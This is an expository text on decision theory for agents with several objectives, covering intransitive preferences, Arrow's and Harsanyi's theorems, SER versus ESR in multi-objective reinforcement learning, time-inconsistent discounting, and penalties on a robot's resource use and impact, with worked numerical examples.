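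Tversky describes a car buyer who does the same. The buyer starts with the simplest model at $2,089 and accepts power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras one by one, because each adds little to the price. The car then costs $2,593, and the buyer may decide that the extras together aren't worth $504 and prefer the plain model. Tversky also used the rule to design experiments, and some people in them chose in cycles.

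Whether a cycle appears can depend on whether the tolerance includes its endpoint. Bar-Hillel and Margalit adapt the hiring example with three candidates, who have IQs of 115, 117 and 120 and 7, 3 and 0 years of experience, respectively. They say the employer's preferences form a cycle, but in their wording the employer ignores only IQ differences of less than three points. The last two candidates differ by exactly three, so the employer prefers the one with the higher IQ, and there is no cycle. Under Tversky's wording, a difference of exactly three is within the tolerance, so the employer chooses between those two by experience, which produces the cycle.

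Rounding the impact scores before comparing them would restore Transitivity, but the ranking would depend on where the rounding cutoffs fall. If 3 and 4 round to the same value and 5 rounds to a higher one, the robot ranks Q first, then P, then R. If 4 and 5 round to the same value and 3 rounds to a lower one, it ranks P first, then R, then Q. Some planning algorithms instead measure the allowed slack from the best plan on the whole menu, a method that belongs with lexical priority.

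### Rescaling each pair

Objectives often come in different units, such as minutes, watts and broken cups. A common remedy rescales each objective so that the worst score becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, and then adds the results. If the robot takes the worst and best scores from the two plans it is comparing, then on every objective where the plans differ, the better plan gets 1 and the worse one gets 0. A plan's total is therefore the number of objectives on which it is ahead. Between A and B, A gets 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and B gets 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The totals for the other pairs are also 2 and 1, so the robot again prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

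Rescaling a pair erases the size of every difference. B is ahead of A by two points on low impact, and A is ahead by one point on each of the other objectives, but all three differences become 1. The rule is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights change with the pair, because dividing by the range gives the smallest weight to the objective with the largest difference. The weights on task value, resource saving and low impact are 1, 1 and ½ when the robot compares A with B; 1, ½ and 1 when it compares B with C; and ½, 1 and 1 when it compares C with A.

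Adding importance weights after rescaling doesn't necessarily prevent a cycle. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, A beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, B beats C by 0.7 to 0.3, and C beats A by 0.6 to 0.4. The same weights applied to the original scores rank A first, then B, then C. For these three plans, the rescaled comparisons form a cycle whenever every weight is below one half. If one weight exceeds one half, that objective decides every comparison.

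If the robot takes the worst and best scores from the full menu instead, A gets 1 + 0.5 + 0, B gets 0.5 + 0 + 1, and C gets 0 + 1 + 0.5, so all three tie at 1.5. No cycle can appear within a menu, because the robot uses the same scale for every plan on it, but the scale changes with the menu. Adding a plan with scores (1,1,5) widens the range for low impact, and A comes first with 1.5, ahead of C with 1.25 and B with 1. Adding (9,1,1) instead widens the range for task value, and C comes first with 1.5, ahead of B with 1.125 and A with 0.75. The robot wouldn't choose the added plan in either case, but which plan is added determines which of the other three it picks, an effect called menu dependence. To avoid this, the designer can fix the end points of each scale in advance, for example at the physical limits of the machine, which turns the rule into a weighted sum with fixed weights.

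*Pairwise Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) proposes a gentler kind of rescaling as a theory of how people choose. It draws on evidence that brains encode quantities relative to one another, which lets neurons with a limited range of responses register both small and large differences. In the basic model, an option that scores x on an attribute gets x/(x + y) when compared with an option that scores y, and these values are added across attributes. Against B, A gets 3/5 + 2/3 + 1/4, or about 1.52, and B gets about 1.48. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so the plans still form a cycle even though the sizes of the scores now matter. When all three plans are on the menu, the model adds each plan's results against the other two, and they tie at exactly 3.

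Yet Landry and Webb also prove that with only two attributes, their model ranks options by the product of their scores. Each option then has a single number, so a cycle is impossible. It is not obvious why a third attribute makes cycles possible.

### Tversky's theorem

Tversky found one formula that covers all these rules. In his additive-difference model, an agent prefers x to y when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0.

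Here uᵢ(x) is the value the agent gives to x's score on objective i, and φᵢ is a difference function, which determines how much an advantage on that objective contributes to the total. Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and a disadvantage counts as much as an advantage of the same size, so φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ). The agent is indifferent when the sum is zero.

| Rule | Difference function |
|---|---|
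| Weighted sum | wᵢδ, a straight line |
| Counting, or rescaling within the pair | 1 for any advantage, −1 for any disadvantage, 0 for a tie |
| Tolerance rule | For impact, 0 up to the tolerance and then more than any difference in cost; for cost, δ |
| x/(x + y) rescaling | tanh(δ/2), with uᵢ the logarithm of the score |

The functions for counting and the tolerance rule have jumps, so these two rules are limiting cases of the model. The last row follows because x/(x + y) − y/(x + y) equals the hyperbolic tangent of half the difference between the logarithms of x and y, which is a smooth curve that flattens as the difference grows.

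Tversky saw advantages in comparing options this way. A difference in intelligence between two applicants is easier to judge than the combined value of one applicant's intelligence and emotional stability, because the two quantities have the same units. Dominance is also easy to spot. And people can cancel differences that are roughly equal, as when a house buyer decides that style and location balance out and considers only whether the larger house is worth its higher price.

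His theorem gives the conditions under which such an agent's preferences are transitive:

- With one objective, they always are.
- With two objectives, they are transitive if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive number t. The two functions must have the same shape, up to a change of units.
- With three or more objectives, they are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ with tᵢ positive.

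The workshop plans show how curved difference functions produce cycles. Let uᵢ be the raw scores and let all three objectives have the same difference function φ. A's advantages over B are 1, 1 and −2. B's over C are 1, −2 and 1, and C's over A are −2, 1 and 1. A disadvantage counts as minus φ of its size, so the sum in each case is 2φ(1) − φ(2). If φ is the square root, the sum is 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59, and the robot prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If φ is the square, the sum is 2 − 4 = −2, and the cycle runs the other way. The robot avoids a cycle only if φ(2) is twice φ(1), in which case the three plans tie.

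The same construction can be built from any two amounts a and b. Each of the three plans has advantages of a, b and −(a + b) over the next, one on each objective, and the amounts rotate among the objectives from one comparison to the next. The plans form a cycle unless φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation for all a and b are straight lines through zero.

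This argument assumes that the objectives have the same difference function, and the condition for two objectives justifies that assumption up to a change of units. Suppose an advantage of a on one objective exactly offsets a disadvantage of b on the other. If the agent makes this trade twice, it should be indifferent both times, so by Transitivity an advantage of 2a offsets a disadvantage of 2b. The same holds for any whole number of trades, and Tversky extends the argument to fractions and, by continuity, to all amounts for which the functions are defined. The agent therefore has a constant exchange rate between the two objectives, and φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) with t = b/a. With three or more objectives, the same result holds for any two of them while the rest are tied. All the functions are therefore the same after a change of units, and the argument from rotating plans then shows that they must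 be linear.

The condition for two objectives allows curved functions, but the resulting preferences are always those of a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂. If φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ), the sum of the two functions is positive exactly when t times the advantage on the first objective outweighs the disadvantage on the second. This explains Landry and Webb's result. Their two attributes have the same difference function, so the model ranks options by the sum of the logarithms of their scores, which gives the same order as the product of the scores. With three attributes, the curvature of the hyperbolic tangent affects the preferences, and cycles appear.

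The tolerance rule fails with only two objectives because its function for impact is flat near zero while its function for cost is a straight line, and no change of units turns one into the other. A smooth rule, without the jump at the edge of the tolerance, can also produce a cycle. Suppose the robot cubes differences in impact and leaves differences in cost as they are. P is ahead of Q by 1 on impact and behind by 2 on cost, and Q compares with R in the same way, so the robot prefers Q to P and R to Q. But P is ahead of R by 2 on impact, which becomes 8 when cubed and outweighs its disadvantage of 4 on cost. The robot therefore prefers P to R, which completes a cycle even though the robot uses all the information it has about both objectives.

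With two objectives, a non-linear additive-difference rule can be transitive, as the product rule shows, so Bar-Hillel and Margalit go too far when they write that such a rule "guarantees intransitivity". Their statement can also mislead with three or more objectives, because the theorem covers all the scores that options could have, and the options on a particular menu may well be ranked without a cycle. Tversky says only that Transitivity fails "somewhere in the system", and adds that such failures may be very hard to find for someone who doesn't know the functions.

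The theorem restricts only the functions φᵢ, so the designer can make the values uᵢ as curved as they like. For example, if extra task value matters less the more of it there is, the robot can take the square root of each plan's task value before subtracting one result from the other, and its preferences will be transitive. If it subtracts first and takes the square root of the difference, its preferences may be intransitive.

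### Arrow's theorem with objectives as voters

Counting uses only the order of the plans on each objective, and one might hope that a cleverer rule could do better with the same information. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no such rule exists for voting. His theorem applies to a robot if each objective takes the place of a voter who ranks the plans by their scores. With at least two objectives and at least three plans, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

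- It produces a complete and transitive overall ranking for every possible combination of rankings on the objectives.
- If one plan is ahead of another on every objective, it is also ahead overall.
- The overall order of two plans depends only on their order on each objective, and not on any other plan.
- No single objective determines the overall order whenever it ranks one plan above another.

The proof uses Condorcet's pattern. A set of objectives is decisive if a plan that is ahead on all of them is always ahead overall. The set of all objectives is decisive. Suppose any decisive set with more than one member is divided into two groups, G and H. Suppose also that the objectives in G rank three plans x, y, z, those in H rank them y, z, x, and any others rank them z, x, y.

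1. Both G and H put y above z. Together they are decisive, so y is above z overall.
2. Only G puts x above z. If x is above z overall, G has prevailed against all the other objectives.
3. If x is not above z overall, then z is at least as good as x, and by Transitivity y is above x. Only H puts y above x, so H has prevailed against all the others.

Arrow's conditions also imply that if a set of objectives determines the ranking of one pair of options when all the other objectives rank that pair the opposite way, the set is decisive for every pair. So every decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller decisive set, and repeating the argument leaves a single objective that is decisive for every pair.

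Each rule so far violates at least one of the conditions. Counting violates Transitivity, dominance violates Completeness, and rescaling over the full menu makes the order of two plans depend on which other plans are on the menu. A designer who wants a complete and transitive ranking without menu dependence has two main options.

One way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use a common scale, which specifies how much of one objective makes up for a loss on another. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum, because the weights provide this information. Numerical scores alone are not enough. If the unit and zero point of each objective are arbitrary, changing them should not change the robot's result. But such a change can turn any two different scores into 0 and 1, as rescaling within a pair does, which leaves only their order. So however precise the measurements are, Arrow's problem remains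 if the designer won't say how the units of different objectives compare.

The other way to avoid cycles is to let one objective decide the ranking. In May's experiment, 21 of the 45 students with consistent rankings ordered the partners from most to least intelligent. Arrow called this dictatorship, which is unfair to voters, but there is no such reason to give objectives equal influence. Bar-Hillel and Margalit call the analogy between voters and objectives at least formal, and possibly more, but they concede that majority rule had limited appeal for May's students. A designer who thinks that impact matters more than anything else has no reason to treat it as one vote among three. The designer still needs a rule for plans that tie on impact, and using the next objective to break ties leads to lexical priority.

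One could also use majority counting only when it gives a transitive result. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) denies that this is a practical escape for voting. The approach is more promising for a robot, whose designer may know what kinds of plans it will face. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycle if the options lie along a line and each voter's liking for them rises to a peak and then falls. Plans that run from fast and careless to slow and careful may well fit this description. A, B and C do not, because each comes last on some objective, and the option in the middle of the line could not come last on any.

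### What remains when only Independence is kept

The robot can extend the counting rule to lotteries by averaging each objective separately and preferring the lottery that is ahead on at least two of the three averages. If neither lottery is ahead on two, the robot is indifferent. For plans with certain outcomes and no ties, this rule matches the original one, so A, B and C still form a cycle.

Independence still holds, for the same reason as under dominance. Mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change the sign of any difference between them, so the count stays the same. For example, an even chance of A or C averages (2, 2.5, 1.5), and an even chance of B or C averages (1.5, 2, 2.5). The first lottery is ahead on task value and resource saving, just as A is ahead of B.

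Completeness and Continuity also hold, so Transitivity is the only one of the four axioms that the rule breaks. The robot prefers A to B and B to C, so Continuity requires a mixture of A and C that is exactly as good as B. The even chance of A or C qualifies because it ties with B = (2,1,3) on task value, is ahead on resource saving and is behind on low impact.

The tolerance rule violates Independence as well as Transitivity. The robot prefers P to R because they differ by 2 in impact. But an even chance of P or Q averages (3.5, 9), and an even chance of R or Q averages (4.5, 7). These differ by only 1 in impact, so cost decides, and the robot prefers the mixture with R.

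Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi‐Utility Theory*, showed that any preferences satisfying Independence can be represented by a collection of sets of utility functions, called coalitions, even if they satisfy none of the other three axioms. The agent regards lottery p as at least as good as lottery q if and only if every coalition contains at least one function whose average is at least as high for p as for q, which means that no coalition unanimously favours q. Besides Independence, the theorem assumes only that every lottery is at least as good as itself. Conversely, any collection of coalitions gives preferences that satisfy Independence.

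If there is one coalition with one function, the agent maximises expected utility, as in the standard theory. If there are several coalitions with one function each, the result is Dubra and colleagues' representation of incomplete preferences by a set of utilities.

For the robot that counts objectives, the coalitions are the three pairs: task value and resource saving, resource saving and low impact, and task value and low impact. The robot prefers p to q when both objectives in at least one pair favour p. The theorem requires each coalition to include all weighted averages of its members, but adding them doesn't change the robot's preferences, because a weighted average favours p whenever both members do.

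The other axioms restrict how the coalitions overlap. Hara and colleagues show that preferences satisfying Independence are complete if and only if one can choose the coalitions so that any two of them share a member. If the preferences also satisfy Completeness and Continuity, and the set of outcomes is compact, as any finite set is, then they contain no cycle if and only if one can choose the coalitions so that all of them share a member. The robot's pairs meet the first condition but fail the second, because no objective belongs to all three pairs.

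A designer can therefore remove the cycle by dropping the pair that doesn't include task value. The robot then prefers one lottery to another only if the first is better on task value and on at least one other objective. Every strict preference requires higher task value, and task value can't keep rising around a cycle. The robot still prefers A to B and B to C, but it is indifferent between C and A, so Transitivity still fails, though in a milder way. Task value has a veto but not the complete control it would have under Arrow's theorem, because the robot doesn't strictly prefer a lottery that is worse on both low impact and resource saving.

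This change also gives the robot a best option. Hara and colleagues prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy Independence, Completeness and Continuity and contain no cycle always has a best option among the lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and that at least one sure outcome is among the best. For the robot with the veto, that outcome is plan A. The robot that counts all three objectives equally has no best lottery over A, B and C. For example, equal chances of the three plans average (2, 2, 2), but the robot prefers a lottery that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, which averages (2.05, 2.1, 1.85). For every lottery over the three plans, including that one, there is another it prefers.

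## Weighing objectives under risk

The Pareto agent and the counting robot both compare lotteries by averaging each objective separately. An agent could instead combine each outcome's scores into one number and then average those numbers. The order of these two steps does not matter if the agent combines scores using fixed weights, but with other methods, whether the agent satisfies the axioms can depend on the order.

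### Averaging before or after combining

Multi-objective reinforcement learning has a name for each order. Let G = (G₁, …, Gₙ) be the return, the vector of total rewards that an agent collects on its n objectives in one run. Let u be the function that turns such a vector into a single number, and let E stand for the average over everything that could happen. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the value of a policy, or plan of action, is

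u(E[G₁], …, E[Gₙ]).

Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), it is

E[u(G₁, …, Gₙ)].

SER suits users who care about the average over many runs, and ESR suits those who care about each run. For example, in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), SER applies to a commuter who has a monthly travel budget and wants to be on time at least 75% of the time, while ESR applies to one who cannot be late on any day. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research has used SER, and recommends ESR for decisions made only once, such as a rescue robot's mission or a course of medical treatment.

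Suppose an agent has two objectives and u is the smaller of the two scores, so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. The two methods then give these values:

| Option | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| (10,0) for certain | 0 | 0 |
| (0,10) for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between (10,0) and (0,10) | 5 | 0 |
| Coin toss between (10,10) and (0,0) | 5 | 5 |
| (4,4) for certain | 4 | 4 |

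ESR satisfies all four axioms for any function u, even one that is curved or has jumps, because u assigns each outcome a single number and ESR ranks lotteries by the expected value of that number.

SER violates Independence here. The agent is indifferent between (10,0) and (0,10), so it should remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with (0,10). But mixing (10,0) with (0,10) gives the coin toss, worth 5, while mixing (0,10) with itself gives (0,10), worth 0. Completeness and Transitivity still hold because SER assigns every lottery a number. Continuity also holds, since shifting probability from a worse lottery to a better one moves the value through every level in between.

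Independence can hold even when u is curved. For example, if u is the exponential of x + y, SER ranks lotteries exactly as it would if u were x + y, and all four axioms hold. Independence fails only when u ranks the average vectors in an order that no weighted sum could produce.

The value of 5 for the coin toss makes sense if the agent will toss many times and cares about the smaller of its two totals. Over a hundred tosses, the smaller total averages about 460, compared with 400 from taking (4,4) every time. Over ten tosses, it averages about 38, compared with 40. An agent that applies ESR to the whole series therefore prefers the coin when there are a hundred tosses and (4,4) when there are ten, without violating any axiom. Under SER, each toss is worth 5 however many there will be, which is accurate only for a very long series.

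### Changing the plan after the coin lands

The SER agent prefers the coin toss to (4,4) because the toss's expected return, (5,5), is worth 5, while (4,4) is worth 4. Suppose it can still switch to (4,4) after the coin lands. Heads leaves it with a certain (10,0) and tails with a certain (0,10). Both are worth 0, so the agent switches either way, even though it chose the toss intending to keep the result.

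This can leave the agent worse off. If tossing the coin takes half a point from each objective, the toss is still worth 4.5, so the agent tosses. It then switches and ends up with (3.5, 3.5), when it could have had (4, 4) from the start. An agent that foresaw its own change of mind would take (4, 4) immediately, and one that could bind itself to the result would toss. The ESR agent needs neither foresight nor commitment, because it values the toss at 0 and so wouldn't choose it.

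Independence rules out this behaviour because it makes what the other side of the coin would have brought irrelevant once the coin has landed. The SER agent plans to accept (10,0) on heads only because tails would bring (0,10). After the coin lands heads, (0,10) no longer affects the agent's averages.

Plans can also change when there is no randomness. Rodriguez-Soto describes "contradictory policies", which look optimal from the starting point but worse than an alternative later on. In one of his examples, u is the sum of the squared scores. The agent first collects (1,0) and then chooses between (0,6) and (4,4). From the start, the totals are (1,6) and (5,4), which give u values of 37 and 41, so the agent plans to take (4,4). At the second step, if it considers only the rewards still to come, the values are 36 and 32, so it takes (0,6). An algorithm that evaluates policies only from the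 starting point does not detect this change.

Remembering past returns solves the problem in this case. Chouaki and colleagues' algorithm bases each choice on the return collected so far as well as the current situation. An agent that remembers its return of (1,0) still compares 37 with 41 and keeps to its plan. Remembering returns doesn't help the SER agent with the coin, because it has collected nothing when the coin lands. To keep to its plan, that agent would have to consider what it would have received if the coin had landed the other way.

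### Harsanyi's theorem with objectives in place of persons

Harsanyi's theorem, which concerned the preferences of a group, explains why curved functions cause trouble under SER. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states a version for an agent with several objectives. It has three assumptions:

- The ranking of lotteries by each objective satisfies the four axioms, so each objective i has an expected utility Vᵢ.
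- The agent's overall ranking also satisfies the four axioms.
- If two lotteries are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall. Pitis calls this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the overall expected utility is a weighted sum of the individual ones plus a constant:

V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + … + wₙVₙ(p).

If each Vᵢ is simply the average score on objective i, the third assumption says that only the average scores matter. The proof for two objectives then goes like this:

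1. The overall ranking satisfies the axioms, so it has an expected utility V. The V of a mixture is the mixture of the V's.
2. Lotteries with the same average scores have the same V. So V depends only on the averages x and y, and we can write it as F(x, y).
3. Mixing two lotteries mixes their average scores in the same proportion. F must therefore turn a mixture of two points into the same mixture of their values.
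4. Suppose the agent can obtain (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A point (x, y) in the triangle between them is a mixture that gives (1,0) probability x, (0,1) probability y and (0,0) the rest. Its value is (1 − x − y)F(0,0) + xF(1,0) + yF(0,1).
5. This equals c + w₁x + w₂y, with c = F(0,0), w₁ = F(1,0) − F(0,0) and w₂ = F(0,1) − F(0,0). Any attainable point outside the triangle can be mixed with points inside it, so the same formula applies there.

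The weights can be zero or negative, because Pareto indifference applies only when every objective ranks two options equally. Pitis chose this weak condition to allow for deviant preferences. For example, if everyone in a group except a sociopath is indifferent, the group may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. If the overall ranking must also respect Pareto dominance, all the weights are positive.

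An agent with a curved rule must therefore give up one of the assumptions. The SER agent with the smaller-score rule cares only about averages and gives up Independence. The ESR agent with the same rule satisfies the axioms but cares about more than averages. It values the toss between (10,10) and (0,0) at 5 and the toss between (10,0) and (0,10) at 0, although each objective has an even chance of 10 or 0 in both. It therefore violates the third assumption, which prohibits caring about whether high scores occur together.

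The theorem allows an agent to have a different attitude to risk for each objective. For example, an agent satisfies all three assumptions if it takes the square root of each score in each outcome, averages the roots for each objective, and adds the averages. Each Vᵢ is then an average square root. If the agent instead averages the scores before taking the square roots, it breaks Independence in the same way as the SER agent with the smaller-score rule. Similarly, Pitis notes that when machine-learning work adds up powers of the objectives' values, those values and the total can't both be expected utilities unless the power is 1.

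The theorem also assumes that all the rankings use the same probabilities. This is easy to satisfy when the objectives belong to one agent, but not when a robot serves several people with different beliefs. Pitis suggests using the robot's own probabilities for everyone, so that it serves the preferences people would have if they shared its information. Those preferences may differ from their actual ones.

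### The fungibility theorem and changing weights

Harsanyi's theorem gives someone who doesn't already accept the axioms no reason to adopt them. *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 post by Nisan on the forum LessWrong, offers a different argument, which it credits to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. It evaluates whole-life policies by their expected scores on several values, and assumes that the agent can randomise, so any mixture of two attainable score vectors is also attainable. It concludes that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the expected scores, with non-negative weights.

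With two objectives, each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its average scores. The attainable points form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. If a policy is Pareto optimal, this region doesn't overlap with the quadrant of points that are better on both objectives. A straight line through the policy's point can then separate the attainable region from the better points. The slope of this line gives the relative weights of the two objectives. With more than two objectives, a hyperplane replaces the line.

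For example, suppose the agent can choose (10,0), (0,10), (4,4) or any mixture of them. A coin toss between the first two averages (5,5), which is better than (4,4) on both objectives, so no non-negative weights give (4,4) the highest weighted sum unless both are zero. If we replace (4,4) with (6,6), the new option is Pareto optimal, and it has the highest weighted sum whenever the first objective has between 40% and 60% of the total weight.

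So an agent whose policy maximises no weighted sum could raise its average score on at least one objective without lowering its average on any other. This is a good argument only if the agent wants high average scores, and commenters on the essay question whether it does. One commenter imagines someone who survives for about as many days as the smaller of their supplies of food and water. A coin toss between 1000 units of food and 1000 units of water averages 500 of each, so it dominates a guaranteed 100 of each. But the guaranteed option keeps the person alive for about a hundred days, and the coin toss for only one.

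A participant points out in reply that this person violates the theorem's assumptions. With three units of water, they would rather have three units of food for certain than a 50% chance of seven, so they don't want to maximise expected food even when their water is fixed. The participants then consider a case where survival equals food multiplied by water. Here, maximising expected food is the right goal when the amount of water is certain, but not when two options only offer the same average amount of water. One participant concedes that the things people usually list as their values, such as their own happiness and everyone's total happiness, probably don't satisfy the condition either.

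Fairness raises a similar problem. A parent with one piece of candy and two children, Alice and Bob, might prefer to toss a coin for the candy rather than give it directly to either child. We can restore Independence by treating "Alice gets it after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Alice gets it because I chose her". But then the fungibility theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that the values don't depend on the agent's own use of randomness. A parent who values the toss itself can satisfy the axioms without maximising a weighted sum of what each child expects to receive.

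The theorem provides weights for each Pareto-optimal choice, but the same weights may not fit all of an agent's choices. For example, an agent might always maximise the smaller of its two average scores. If it can mix (10,0) and (0,10), it picks (5,5), which corresponds to equal weights. If it can mix (20,0) and (0,5), it picks (4,4), which corresponds to weights of 1 and 4. Both choices are Pareto optimal, but equal weights would favour (20,0) in the second case, and weights of 1 and 4 would favour (0,10) in the first.

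One answer in the discussion is that the agent should choose one plan in advance that covers every menu it might face. If the two menus are equally likely, picking (5,5) from the first and (4,4) from the second gives an average of (4.5, 4.5). Picking (0,10) from the first and (20,0) from the second gives an average of (10,5), which is better on both objectives. An agent that plans this way makes only one decision, so it needs only one set of weights.

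Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, objected that these weights depend on the agent's beliefs, and the essay now includes the objection. If the two menus are equally likely, the plan with the highest minimum score averages (6, 6), and the corresponding weights are 1 and 4. If the first menu has a 90% chance, the best plan averages (5.5, 5.5), and the weights are equal, although the agent's values have not changed. The essay leaves open which weights the agent should use if new evidence raises the first menu's probability from 50% to 90%.

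The objection undermines the idea that the weights measure how much the agent cares about each objective. A designer may even have to find the preferred policy by some other method before calculating the weights, in which case calculating them adds nothing to the decision. But the objection does not justify every way of deciding without weights. Given a fixed set of beliefs, if a policy maximises no weighted sum, another policy does better on at least one objective and no worse on the others.

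### Which utility functions have a best policy

An agent can rank all its policies and still have no best one. In *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto works out when a best policy exists in environments with finitely many states and actions. The paper extends the work of Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024) from scalarised expected returns (SER) to expected scalarised returns (ESR).

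Under SER, a continuous function u guarantees a best policy from any given state, because the attainable averages form a closed and bounded region and a continuous function on such a region always has a maximum. The policy can be stationary, meaning it uses the same probabilities whenever the agent is in the same state.

An agent may have no best choice even if u rises with every score. Suppose the agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and u(x, y) is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. If the agent picks (1, 0) with probability p, the expected scores are (p, 1 − p), and their value under u is 2 − p/2 for any positive p. A smaller positive p is therefore always better, but at p = 0 the agent loses the bonus and the value drops to 1. The jump also violates Continuity, because no mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is exactly as good as (0, 1.2), although (0, 1.2) lies between them in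 value.

ESR can lack a best policy even though it satisfies all four axioms. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (1,0) and (0,1000), with each reward worth a tenth as much as it would have been one step earlier. Its utility is the sum of the two totals if both are positive, and negative otherwise, so it needs to take (1,0) at least once. Taking it first gives a utility of about 112, second about 1011 and third about 1101. Waiting one more step always increases the utility, but if the agent never takes (1,0), its first total stays at zero and its utility is negative.

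Rodriguez-Soto also claims that a continuous function guarantees a best stationary policy under ESR. The claim relies on an unproved conjecture that stationary policies can produce any return that other policies can. But the claim fails even where the conjecture holds. Suppose an agent chooses between (1,0) and (0,1) at every step, each reward counts half as much as the one before, and u is the smaller of the two totals. Taking (1,0) once and (0,1) forever after gives totals of 1 and 1. The two totals always add up to 2, so no policy can do better. A stationary policy either takes the same action forever, for a utility of 0, or randomises and averages less than 1. The best policy has to depend on something besides the current state, such as the number of steps taken or the rewards already collected.

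When the agent ignores what it collected earlier, it is harder to find one policy that is best from every state. Rodriguez-Soto shows that such a policy exists under SER if u is an increasing function of a weighted sum. By Harsanyi's theorem, these are also the functions for which SER satisfies all four axioms. Under ESR, the result covers only weighted sums, possibly with a constant added, because an increasing function can change the agent's attitude to risk.

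He also asks which preferences a utility function can express. The function only has to pick out the same best policies as the preferences do in a given environment. It doesn't have to reproduce the whole ranking, which is impossible for some preferences, such as strict lexical priority. He claims that a function that picks out the best policies exists whenever the preferences are complete and transitive and there is a best policy at every state.

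The proof for SER assigns high utility to the best average vectors and 0 to all the others. The proof for ESR does the same with whole distributions of returns, which fails because the expected utility of a coin toss is fixed by the utilities of its two outcomes. An agent that strictly prefers a fair coin toss between (10,0) and (0,10) to either outcome is a counterexample. Its preferences can be complete and transitive, with the toss as the single best policy, but under ESR the toss can never have higher expected utility than both outcomes. A designer who wants the agent to prefer the toss has to either use SER and accept the violation of Independence, or make the toss part of the outcome.

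### Objectives discounted at different rates

Fixed weights keep all four axioms at any one time, but an agent that uses them can still undermine its own plans if some objectives are more urgent than others. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play every day. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so tomorrow's play counts half as much as today's. Work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values with equal weights:

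| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans. The example involves no uncertainty, and the agent's ranking satisfies all four axioms on each day. But the agent violates a further condition, dynamic consistency, which requires its preferences today about tomorrow's actions to match the preferences it will have tomorrow.

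The mismatch arises because different discount factors change the objectives' relative weights. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two objectives' values, as judged tomorrow, for what happens from tomorrow on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, the agent ranks tomorrow's options today by w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. Tomorrow it will rank them by w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If both objectives matter, the two rankings are guaranteed to agree only if γ₁ = γ₂. Pitis uses this mismatch to prove an impossibility theorem. If objectives can have different discount factors and the agent's preferences depend only on its current state, no overall ranking can satisfy all of the following conditions: the four axioms, Pareto indifference, dynamic consistency, and two technical conditions.

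The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.7, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works, as planned. The agent only needs to remember one extra number for each objective, not its whole history.

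To stay consistent, the agent must increase the weight of work relative to play by a factor of 1.8 every day, so after ten days it is about 357 times its starting value. The agent's first-day preferences determine everything it does later, even if its tastes change. Pitis regards this as a strong reason not to insist on dynamic consistency over long periods, and proposes "historical discounting", in which the influence of past weights gradually fades.

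He tests it on an agent whose preference shifts over ten steps from daily play to occasional play. If past weights have no influence, the agent plays for five steps and then once every ten, and its plan is worth 2.635 by its first-day preferences. If the influence of past weights fades by 2% per step, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays once every ten. This plan is worth 3.198, almost as much as the 3.2 from playing once and working forever, and it also accommodates the agent's later preferences.

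## Penalties and limits on resource use and impact

Designers usually want a robot to do its task well while keeping resource use and impact low. They can penalise it for using resources or disturbing its surroundings, or they can cap either one. From here on, the first number in a pair is task value and the second is the amount of resource use or impact, so a lower second number is better. Suppose the robot can do a small job (4,4), a large job (10,6), or nothing (0,0).

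### A fixed price

The robot scores each outcome by its task value minus a fixed weight λ times its combined resource use and impact, and it ranks lotteries by their average score. It can also give resource use and impact separate fixed weights. Either way, the score is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so all four axioms hold.

The difficulty is choosing the price. Here are the scores of the three plans at three different prices:

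| Price per unit of cost | Small job | Large job | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The large job ranks first at any penalty weight below 10/6, or about 1.67, and doing nothing ranks first at any higher weight. No weight ranks the small job first, even though a cautious designer might well want it. If the designer starts with a high weight and slowly lowers it, the robot does nothing until the weight falls below 10/6, then switches straight to the large job, the most heavily penalized plan.

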